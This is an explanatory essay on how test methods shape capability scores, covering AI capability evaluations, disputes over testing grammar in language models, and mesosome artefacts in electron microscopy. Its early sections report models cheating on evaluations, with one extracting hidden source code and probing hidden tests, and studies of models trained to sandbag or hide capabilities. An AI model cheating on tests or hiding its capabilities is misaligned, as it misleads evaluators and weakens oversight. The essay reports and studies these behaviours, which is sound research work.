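Someone who can run all five methods and recognise a correct answer would solve 92% of the tasks in the example. The figure is misleading only if they get one attempt or can't check the answers, so testers should report how many attempts a score allows.

Evaluators should also report how many methods they tried, because the best result from 50 methods is likely to owe more to luck than the best from five. The AI Security Institute has its researchers share negative results as well as positive ones to avoid duplicated work and improve its methods. The same records would also help readers judge how much picking the best result had inflated a score.

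### What makes a success valid

A high score may also come from something other than the capability being tested. The harness may have supplied the solution, or the model may have found a leaked answer or cheated.

Greenblatt and colleagues use the example of translating single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary would supply the capability it was meant to test. Testers can check for this by running the same harness with a much weaker model. If the weaker model does almost as well, the harness probably accounts for most of the performance. The result is still relevant to what a person could achieve with both the model and the harness, but it is poor evidence about the model itself.

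CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguishes two kinds of cheating in its own tests. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by searching the internet for a guide to a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring, for example by turning off the checks in a program or writing code that works only for the tests the grader runs.

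The treatment of cheating can change a result enormously. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

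| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding those attempts could overestimate it if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts would be the ones that were going well. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

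The estimate of over 270 hours is not a valid measure of the model's ability to do the tasks as set. It is also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with these tasks unreliable. But the exploits are evidence that the model can find weaknesses in the software around it, which matters to anyone who plans to contain a model with software.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published evaluation, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. A more direct solution would be to close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the affected tasks again. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks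 can influence how often a model cheats, so these changes might also produce more honest attempts.

Cheating made much less difference to METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found 14 cases, about 4% of the runs it checked, and counting them as failures reduced the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

Failures can be invalid too. After reviewing failed runs, METR identified seven faulty tasks, some of which had ambiguous instructions. Leaving them out raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Testers who want an upper limit may be tempted to correct unfair failures but not lucky successes, so they should check both in the same way.

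### Models trained to hide what they can do

Testers usually can't tell how much of a capability a method has missed, because they don't know the true upper limit. Some researchers have avoided this problem by training models to hide a capability, so they know roughly how strong the hidden capability is.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed what each model could do. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password. Their tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

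The researchers found that further training on a few good examples usually recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed several hundred examples, perhaps because each one carried less information than a full written solution. Training worked less well when many of the examples were wrong or the model couldn't imitate them. Rewarding the model for better answers often worked even without good examples, as long as the researchers could recognise a good answer and their poor examples were not too bad. The lack of good examples is a concern for capabilities beyond those of human experts, since nobody may be able to provide them.

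In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues studied whether testers could recover hidden capabilities. Later that year, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues gave testers the harder job of working out which models were sandbagging, or concealing their true capabilities. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify which two. Using prompts, the models' written answers and measurements of their internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

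Prompting was particularly unreliable. One sandbagging model improved less with prompting than some of the honest models did, and different honest models responded to different prompts. The testers therefore had no good way to tell whether a higher score meant a model had been sandbagging.

Training on a single correct demonstration recovered all of the hidden performance in both sandbagging models, though the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. That model gained about 35 percentage points on a set of hacking exercises, while entering its password restored only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the concealment. Some of the extra gain may be selection bias, because the team's procedure was to keep the version of the trained model that improved most on the test.

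Honest models sometimes improved as well, including one that gained 10 points on difficult science questions. In noughts and crosses, many models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from that game. A tester who took the highest score without checking its validity would have mistaken this copying for skill.

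It was hard to tell sandbagging from ordinary improvement, but a tester who only wants to know the upper limit does not always need to. If people who might misuse a model could give it the same training, its improved performance is relevant whether or not it was sandbagging before. If they could only send it messages, the trained model's score may overstate what they could get it to do.

These experiments may make training look more reliable than it is. Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of its own goals. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model, and the tasks had clear right answers. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that success with easily unlocked models is weak evidence about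 an elicitation method, and they have built test models that resist more of the usual methods.

*Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out that if even training a model with rewards failed to bring out a dangerous capability, this would strengthen the case that the model is safe, but a model that recognised the purpose of the training might hide the capability throughout.

Testers therefore often look for other evidence that a model's test results don't understate its capabilities. METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign of reasoning about underperforming. METR's automatic monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier check, so it could have missed some cases. METR also relied on, but had not independently verified, OpenAI's assurance that the company had not deliberately suppressed relevant capabilities.

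### What safety frameworks ask of testers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they assess serious risks. They must minimise the risk that they overlook capabilities or that the model deceives them during testing. The measures in the chapter include changing the harness, tools and computing budget, and training the model further.

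The chapter also sets two minimum standards for choosing methods. The elicitation must match what relevant malicious actors could do and the conditions in which the developer expects people to use the model. Testing only with the method closest to the system's native behaviour could meet the second standard but would often fail the first.

The chapter also requires evaluators to address practical reasons for low scores. They need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff time to find software bugs and refusals that lower the results, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. The chapter suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

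These requirements leave much to testers' judgement. Testers must decide which malicious actors are relevant, and nobody can be certain that a test has matched the methods those actors will discover later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point. The developer promised to use prompting, further training and tools to avoid underestimating capabilities, but did not justify why these efforts would match those of the relevant malicious actors.

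Developers also differ in the products and risks they test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practices of eight developers with the code. It records the practice of giving a model five attempts at a question and counting the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. This may be a sensible way to estimate what a persistent user could achieve.

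*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower limits and disclose how they obtained them, since someone with a better harness or more computing power may get better results. Release decisions still need an estimate of the upper limit, so METR (2025) asks for safety margins as well as state-of-the-art elicitation in its template for safety frameworks. If a developer would add safeguards at a score of 80, it might choose to add them when its best valid score reached 70. The developer has to set the margin by judging how much the tests have missed, because the tests themselves can't measure that.

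### When the question is usual behaviour

Results under realistic conditions take priority when testers want to know how a system usually behaves in use. The European Commission makes a related distinction between capabilities and propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. One success in 100 attempts may be enough to show that a model has a capability, even though its success rate is only 1%. For a company that runs the model as method A does, the relevant score is still 35.

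Ordinary benchmarks can overestimate performance in use. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and software can check whether they were done correctly. In its follow-up work, agents did much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their results. Earlier agents could solve difficult programming tasks that take a person an hour, yet they made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

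METR treats its benchmark results as rough upper limits on what agents will achieve in practice. This is consistent with calling a capability score a lower limit, because a better harness might raise a model's score on the same tidy programming tasks, while missing information and unclear instructions could still lower its performance on real work.

Realistic conditions also matter for estimating how often a model will cheat. Cheating can depend on the prompt and the wording of the task, so a company should measure it with its own instructions and typical assignments. Copying the tools and budget of ordinary use may not be enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily identify METR's tasks as tests, so a company would do better to test the model on samples of its real work.

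## Tests of grammar: probabilities or answers

The second premise of the argument for discarding results is that one method is closest to the system's native behaviour. Tests of grammar in language models should be a favourable case for this premise. Researchers can measure a model's probabilities directly or ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. In one dispute, the same two models scored close to chance when researchers asked for judgements and close to 100% when other researchers compared probabilities.

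Measuring a model's probabilities directly is clearly the closest way to find out which words it expects. It is harder to say which method is closest to what the model knows about grammar, because a sentence can be improbable for many reasons besides bad grammar. The answer also varies between models. For one recent post-trained model, asking the model worked better than measuring its probabilities.

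### One sentence, two tests

Hu and Levy illustrate the two methods with the words "The keys to the cabinet". The next verb must agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is" to "are".

A researcher can measure this directly by giving the model those five words and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. To test it by prompting, the researcher tells the model that a sentence begins with those words, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the same two probabilities after the question.

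Suppose that after the five words alone, the model gives "are" a probability of 30% and "is" 5%. It passes this test because the correct verb is more probable. After the question, most of the probability may go to other ways of starting a reply, such as "The" or a quotation mark. If the model then gives "is" 2% and "are" 1%, it fails the second test.

If a model answered the question perfectly, its probabilities for the next word would be the same in both tests, so a difference shows that its answer does not match its own predictions. For predicting words, the second premise is true almost by definition, because the direct measurement is the prediction. But for grammar, the researcher still has to infer from the probabilities whether the model has learned the rule.

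### Hu and Levy's experiments

Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks:

- Predicting the last word of a sentence, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from recent news.
- Choosing the more plausible of two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", with 395 pairs.
- Judging whether a single sentence is good English, with sentences from 735 pairs.
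- Choosing the better of two sentences, with the same 735 pairs.

They tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For each task they made one direct measurement and tried three wordings of the question or instruction.

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best result. But the smallest Flan-T5 model predicted the last word better when prompted to act as a writing assistant, and two of the OpenAI models did relatively well with one of the questions about plausible endings. The results of the two methods correlated less as the task and the wording moved further from plain word prediction.

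Every model that scored above chance did better when it saw both sentences in the same question than when it had to judge each sentence alone. So even among prompting methods, how researchers present the sentences can affect the scores.

Hu and Levy concluded only that a failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They tried just three wordings, without worked examples in the prompt, and left out chat models because OpenAI's software did not give access to those models' token probabilities. Their results give no reason to ignore the correct answers a model gives when prompted.

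### Why small models suffer more

Hu and Frank asked whether the extra demands of answering a question affect weak models more than strong ones, as they do with young children. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the grammar test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences, then asked it which sentence was more grammatical.

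The gap between the methods was generally smaller in larger models, for both grammar and word prediction. The statistical evidence for this was much stronger for word prediction than for grammar, where the *p*-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In two families, Pythia and OLMo, the gap for grammar hardly changed with size. Models of every size in these families scored close to chance on the question, so it may be that none was large enough to benefit.

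Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten stages of its training. Its direct score for word prediction rose quickly and then levelled off, while its score on the question kept improving. A researcher who only asked questions would have concluded that the model learned to predict these words later than it did.

If the extra demands of answering a question fully explained the gap between the two methods, the gap should shrink towards zero as models improve, but it should not reverse. One model in a later study did better when asked than when its probabilities were measured directly, so the direct measurement must have missed some of its ability.

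### Eighty sentences and a bias towards "yes"

The best-known dispute over these methods began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They wanted to know whether models can tell possible sentences from impossible ones, as people can. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, and repeated every question ten times. Half of the sentences were grammatical, and the set covered eight topics, including agreement and the order of adverbs.

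Because half the sentences were grammatical, each model's overall accuracy and its share of "yes" answers together determine how well it did on each kind of sentence:

| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" answers | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
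| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

None of these models did much better than 50%, the score a model would get by always answering "yes". They also contradicted themselves. When text-davinci-002 was asked the same question repeatedly about an ungrammatical sentence, its previous answer did not significantly predict its next one.

The models' inconsistency did not explain their low scores. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%. They also gave the sentences to 80 native speakers of English, who were far more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical sentences and, unlike the models, became more consistent with repetition.

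A bias towards "yes" can hide a model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% after a grammatical sentence and 70% after an ungrammatical one, it will usually accept both, even though its probabilities differ. In the table, text-davinci-003 accepted 95% of the grammatical sentences and a little over 80% of the ungrammatical ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

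Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that the models had not understood the question, and replied that the software had shown no error messages. This is weak evidence, because a model can misread a question and still reply. They also argued that if researchers excuse a model from every test it fails, nobody can ever refute the claim that it has human-like abilities. This is a better argument, but it does not rule out comparing probabilities, because a model can fail that test too, for example by usually giving "The keys to the cabinet is" a higher probability than "The keys to the cabinet are".

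### The same models with pairs of sentences

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-examined the 80 sentences. They paired each one with a sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, which linguists call a minimal pair. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its partner. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so the effects of length, topic and word rarity mostly cancel out.

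With this method, the models scored at or near 100% on every topic except sentences with several nested clauses, such as "The cake that the boy who the dog chased dropped was ruined". Without "dropped", the sentence is ungrammatical, but many readers do not notice the missing verb. The people in the original study got only 47.1% of the nested sentences right.

People were also less likely to judge a sentence grammatical the more improbable it was under the model compared with its partner, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. This makes it less likely that the models succeeded because of an accident in how the researchers wrote the pairs.

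Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the answers that Dentella and colleagues had treated as correct. For instance, 43% of people accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. Some apparent mistakes, by people and perhaps by models, may reflect differences in how people speak.

Finally, they noticed that people had chosen between two keys, while the models could reply in any form. They gave four models the instructions that people had received, and the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, at least when scored against the original study's answers. So the low scores came partly from the choice of models, since newer ones could answer the same kind of question well.

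### Whether single sentences are a fairer test

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this was a different test. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models had the easier task of ranking two. With the partner sentences and other new ones added, less than half of the material came from the original study.

Leivada and colleagues therefore looked for a probability threshold that would separate all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones. Even the best threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. If anything, these figures are slightly too high, because the team chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same sentences.

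The results for the two davinci models fit into a table with two separate choices, whether to ask or to measure, and whether to use single sentences or pairs:

| Method | One sentence at a time | Two sentences compared |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | 59% and 56% (Dentella and colleagues) | Better than with single sentences, on different material (Hu and Levy) |
| Measuring probabilities | 60% and 58% (Leivada and colleagues) | At or near 100%, except for nested clauses (Hu and colleagues, 2024) |

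Measuring probabilities instead of asking questions made almost no difference with single sentences. When researchers measured probabilities, switching from single sentences to pairs made a difference of about 40 percentage points on most topics. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about whether to compare sentences, although both sides often described it as being about whether to ask questions or measure probabilities. The table gives only a rough idea of how much each choice matters because the sets of sentences were not identical.

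It also makes the second premise harder to apply. Comparing a probability with a threshold and comparing it with a partner's probability are both direct measurements, equally close to the model's basic computation, but they give very different scores. A researcher who wants to keep only the closest method needs another reason to choose between them.

Leivada and colleagues had two other complaints. Hu and colleagues had called the models' abilities human-like after comparing the models' probabilities with people's judgements, although Hu and Levy had warned that the two are not the same. Hu and colleagues had also marked some strange replies as correct. For example, they counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as "C" when the model should have answered "C" for correct or "N" for incorrect.

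The marking was too generous in that case, but Leivada and colleagues do not give corrected scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so it is hard to tell from their reply how much difference it made. Their objection to the comparison with people is stronger. The near-chance answers from text-davinci-002 are good evidence against the claim that it judges sentences as people do. Its success with pairs is still good evidence for the narrower claim that it has learned some rules of grammar, and people's ability to judge single sentences is irrelevant to that claim.

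### Why probability mixes grammar with meaning

The dispute left open why, if a model has learned the rules of grammar, a probability threshold can't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer that a sentence's probability depends both on its grammar and on how likely anyone is to want to express its message.

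They imagine that a writer first chooses a message *m* and then either expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*)

To simplify this, they assume that each message has only one grammatical wording, errors are rare, and the chance of an error does not depend much on the message. A grammatical sentence then has about the same probability as its message. An ungrammatical sentence one error away from it has a probability of about εA × P(*m*), where ε is the chance of an error and A is a constant that allows for the many different errors a writer could make.

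Suppose εA is one in a thousand. The dogs' hunger is a common subject and the archdeacons' hunger is a rare one, so the probabilities might be:

| Message | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs are hungry | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| The archdeacons are hungry | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

In each row, the grammatical sentence is a thousand times more probable. But "The dogs is hungry" is also a thousand times more probable than "The archdeacons are hungry", so no probability threshold can classify all four sentences correctly. Comparing each sentence with its partner does classify them all correctly. The same problem occurs in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

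Another reason a fixed threshold on a sentence's total probability can't work for a whole language is that the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to at most 1. If a model gives "Apple ate I an" a probability of one in a trillion, no more than a trillion sentences can be at least as probable. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than this ungrammatical one. Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for length, but a common message will still be more probable than a rare one.

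### Three predictions and their tests

Hu and colleagues (2025) derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, using two base models for each language.

They predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair would be correlated, because both depend on the probability of the same message. They also predicted that the correlation would be weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. They estimated this difference with a separate model that represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. Both predictions largely held in both languages.

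Giving similar probabilities to sentences that share most of their words is not strong evidence that the models know grammar, because a model that only counted how often each word occurs would do the same. The result does count against the idea that models should give all ungrammatical sentences a probability near zero, which a perfect threshold would require.

The prediction about people is a harder test. If a model gives one sentence in a pair a much lower probability than the other, people should also find that sentence much less acceptable. Hu and colleagues used ratings on a seven-point scale for sentences from a linguistics journal and a Chinese textbook, and found the expected correlation in both English and Chinese. They also predicted that the correlation would weaken when the two sentences differed more in meaning. It did in English, but they found no clear sign of this in Chinese.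 After seeing this result, they suggested two plausible explanations, that the Chinese pairs may have varied too little or that the model used to compare meanings may have been poor.

Finally, they predicted that probability would poorly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when all the sentences are pooled. They measured the separation by the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No score was above 0.75, even after they adjusted the probabilities for length and word frequency. The same models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs.

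Leivada and colleagues had found poor separation, which they could explain by saying that the models have not learned grammar. The prediction alone therefore can't decide between the two views. But a model with no knowledge of grammar should choose correctly in only about half of well-matched pairs, so the 80% accuracy is evidence against this simpler explanation.

The account also shows when a minimal pair will mislead. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but it may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because writers use "he" much more often than "Cordelia". A model could assign the first sentence a higher probability and still have learned the rule. Direct measurement is a good test of grammar only if the researcher has matched the two sentences for meaning, and this depends on careful design rather than on how close the method is to the model.

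Hu and colleagues agree with Firestone that a fair test should suit whoever is taking it. This is a good reason to use different tests for people and models when comparing what they know, but it would not justify saying that a model gives the same judgements as people when it has never had to give any.

### Whether a model's answers report its own probabilities

One defence of prompting is that a model's answers report its own predictions. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether 21 open models' answers about grammar and word prediction match each model's own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of another model with nearly identical knowledge.

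The second model is needed because agreement between a model's answers and its own probabilities is only weak evidence that the answers draw on those probabilities. Suppose a model answers that "Every child has studied" is the better sentence and also gives it a higher probability. The answer may depend in some way on the model's own probabilities, but any other competent model would have given the same answer. If the answers match a very similar model's probabilities just as well as the model's own, they are no evidence that the model has special access to itself.

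Song and colleagues concluded that the models fail this test, and that researchers should not confuse prompted answers with what a model has learned about language. This is a reason not to treat an answer as a reading of the model's probabilities, but it does not show that the answer is wrong about the sentence. A model could have learned from grammar books which sentences people call incorrect, and its answers would then be useful evidence of that knowledge even if they were only weakly related to its own predictions.

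### When asking works better

Most of these studies used English and fairly old models. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the methods in 101 languages with 121,305 minimal pairs. They tested base and post-trained models from six families, using four methods:

- They compared the probabilities of the two sentences on their own.
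- They did the same after adding a short cue in English, such as "The following is a sentence in German."
- They did the same after adding a cue in the language of the test, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch."
- They asked in English which of the two sentences was grammatically correct, and told the model to reply with only "1" or "2".

Chen and Jumelet call the third method the "native prompt" because the cue is in the language being tested. The name does not refer to the model's native behaviour. The method still measures probabilities, since the model does not have to answer anything.

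The table gives the average accuracy across all the languages, for the largest model in each family and for the Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters:

| Model | Sentences alone | Cue in English | Cue in the tested language | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models, average | 81.85% | 83.57% | 83.98% | 70.06% |
| Six post-trained models, average | 78.32% | 80.13% | 80.61% | 69.60% |
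| Gemma 4 31B, base | 85.56% | 88.13% | 88.36% | 84.38% |
| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 76.09% | 79.77% | 78.06% | 82.33% |

Post-trained models scored 9 points higher on average when measured directly than when asked. Direct measurement gave higher scores in five of the six families, but the difference varied widely. Llama 3 scored 79.19% directly and 57.31% when asked, while Qwen 3.5 scored 82.44% and 80.48%. The post-trained Gemma 4 scored more than 6 points higher when asked. Each score has a standard error of at most half a point, so chance variation in the test sentences is very unlikely to explain the gap.

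On the direct measurement alone, Gemma 4 appears to have lost more than 9 points of grammatical ability in post-training. In English, for example, it correctly preferred "Many details remain" to "Many details remains" before post-training, but not afterwards. Chen and Jumelet describe the loss of accuracy in post-trained models as a degradation of grammatical competence. But Gemma 4's score on the question fell by only 2 points, from 84.38% to 82.33%, so it seems to have kept much of the knowledge that the direct measurement no longer detected.

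The two direct scores also come from slightly different procedures. Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain text, but put each sentence inside the developer's chat format for the post-trained models. The fall from 85.56% to 76.09% could therefore be partly due to the format. A chat model rarely has to predict a lone sentence with no request, so its probabilities for such a sentence may be a poor measure of its grammatical ability. Scoring the post-trained model on plain text too would help separate the effect of the format from that of post-training.

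The effect of the cues is another problem for the idea that the method with the fewest additions is best. A cue that names the language gives no information about which verb is correct, but both kinds of cue raised average scores by about 2 points. A cue in the tested language made almost no difference for the languages most common on the internet and helped more for rarer ones. Without a cue, some of a model's errors may come from uncertainty about which language it is processing.

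For the post-trained Gemma 4, the English cue gave a higher score than the cue in the tested language, and the question still gave the highest score. Chen and Jumelet could not translate the full cue into 14 of the languages, including Gothic and Hittite, and used a shorter cue or an existing phrase instead.

Their test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, so the methods could rank differently on other parts of grammar. They also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. Reasoning might help a model do better on the question, but its score would then reflect what it can work out as well as what it has already learned.

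These results show that a researcher can't settle the second premise once for all language models. They don't show that asking the model is the closest method in general. There is good reason to think direct measurement is closest to a base model's knowledge of grammar when the sentence pairs are well matched, but for a post-trained model the researcher has to check whether it is.

### Multiple-choice tests of chat models

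The same choice arises in ordinary multiple-choice tests. A tester can give a model a question with options A to D and compare the probabilities of the four letters as the first token of the reply. This is quick and gives an answer for every question. The tester can also let the model write its reply and then work out which option the model chose.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a chat model gives "The" a probability of 80% as the first token, "A" 6% and "B" 4%. A tester who compares only the letters will record A. But the model will usually begin with "The", and may well go on to write "The correct answer is B". The 6% for "A" is also ambiguous, because "A" can be an ordinary word at the start of a sentence. The probabilities accurately describe how the response will begin, but they may have little to do with the answer the user reads.

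Hu and Frank's tests of reasoning include a similar case. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people say that the coat costs $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. On puzzles of this kind, they compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting one. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave various other answers much higher probabilities, so they could get credit for an answer they would hardly ever write.

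A company that wants to know how often customers of its chat product will get the right answer should score the written answers, since these are closer to actual use. The tester then needs a rule for marking the replies, and a careless rule can mark nonsense as correct, as the reply about John and Karen shows. Telling the model to reply with a single letter makes marking easier but can stop it from working through the problem first. Comparing the probabilities of the full answers may reveal more about what a base model has learned, because a base model may not reply to the question at all.

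## When the rival results are artefacts, and when they are not

Researchers who discard a rival method's results usually assume that the method created the disagreement, which is the third premise of the argument for discarding them. This was true when microscopists prepared bacteria with chemicals and saw a structure that most biologists now think living bacteria do not have. It is less certain in infant psychology, where some psychologists argue that questions hide what young children understand. They measure where the children look instead, but other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the results.

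### Three ways to prepare a bacterium

An electron microscope works in a vacuum, where liquid water evaporates immediately. For about 50 years, as Dubochet (1987) explains in *Life, Liquids and Cryo-Electron Microscopy*, microscopists therefore removed all the water from their specimens and tried to change the structure as little as possible.

In chemical fixation, the microscopist adds a substance such as glutaraldehyde or osmium tetroxide to stop the cells' activity and hold their parts in place. The microscopist then embeds the cells in plastic, cuts them into very thin slices and stains the slices with heavy metals to make the membranes visible.

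Freeze-fracture can do without the fixative. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with a thin layer of metal, and examines this metal copy under the microscope. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, Nanne Nanninga (2023) recalls that yeast cells frozen for this technique could grow again after thawing, which is good evidence that freezing had not badly damaged them.

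Frozen-hydrated sectioning also keeps the water in the specimen. Ordinary ice crystals expand and damage the cell, but very fast freezing produces a glassy ice without crystals, according to Caltech's online atlas of cells. The microscopist cuts slices from the frozen cells and views them directly, without a stain. *Cryo-electron microscopy of vitrified specimens* points out that freeze-fracture begins with a frozen cell but still ends with a dry specimen. If "closest to native" means the least interference, frozen-hydrated sectioning is the closest of the three.

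### What biologists thought mesosomes were

In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier noticed dense bodies near the edges of chemically fixed bacteria. Philip Fitz-James named them "mesosomes" in 1960. They looked like bags of folded membrane attached to the cell membrane.

Biologists proposed many functions for mesosomes. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, thought they might be the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. Antoinette Ryter's slices of *Bacillus subtilis* led to a model in which a mesosome attached the cell's DNA to its membrane, then divided in two and separated the copies. Other suggestions included photosynthesis, secretion and spore formation.

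*Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (Higgins and Daneo-Moore, 1974) reports that most of these proposals relied on where the mesosomes were and how many a cell contained. Nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that occurred only in mesosomes, so biologists had no chemical test to confirm what they saw in the microscope.

### Removing the fixative

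A gentler method did not immediately expose the problem. In *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching*, Nanninga (1968) described the surfaces of mesosomes in detail, using a variant of freeze-fracture. He also thought that osmium tetroxide preserved the membranes surprisingly well.

He changed his mind after comparing fixed and unfixed cells more closely. For *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation* (Nanninga, 1971), he froze and fractured some young cells directly and fixed others with osmium tetroxide first. He saw only a few mesosomes in the unfixed cells but many in the fixed ones. He used freeze-fracture for both groups, so the difference could not have come from comparing fractured cells with sliced ones.

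Nanninga thought that mesosomes might exist in living cells but need the fixative to stabilise them, or that the fixative might create them by disturbing the membrane. In print he advised only "some care" in drawing conclusions. He later wrote that he had softened his opinion, and that conference audiences had reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore then counted mesosomes in another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*, under several treatments. The table gives the share of cell views that contained one:

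| Treatment before slicing or freezing | Thin slices | Freeze-fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde | 78% | 72% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 66–68% | 65% |
| No fixative, average | Not tested | About 5% |
| No fixative, chilled cells with glycerol | Not tested | 50% |

Slices and fractures gave similar results when the cells received the same fixative. The 65% figure is less trustworthy than the others because it comes from the cleanest fractures. In most of the osmium tetroxide experiments, the fractures were smeared and only 8–14% contained mesosomes. The glutaraldehyde results don't have this problem, and they still differ greatly from those for unfixed cells.

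### Creating a structure or making it visible

Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that mesosomes were real. They first tested one way a fixative might create them. Their earlier work had shown that mesosomes grew when a cell stopped making protein but kept making DNA, so a fixative that stopped protein production sooner than DNA production might make mesosomes grow while the cell was dying. But when they tracked the two processes with radioactive ingredients, they found that the two fixatives they tested quickly stopped the production of both protein and DNA.

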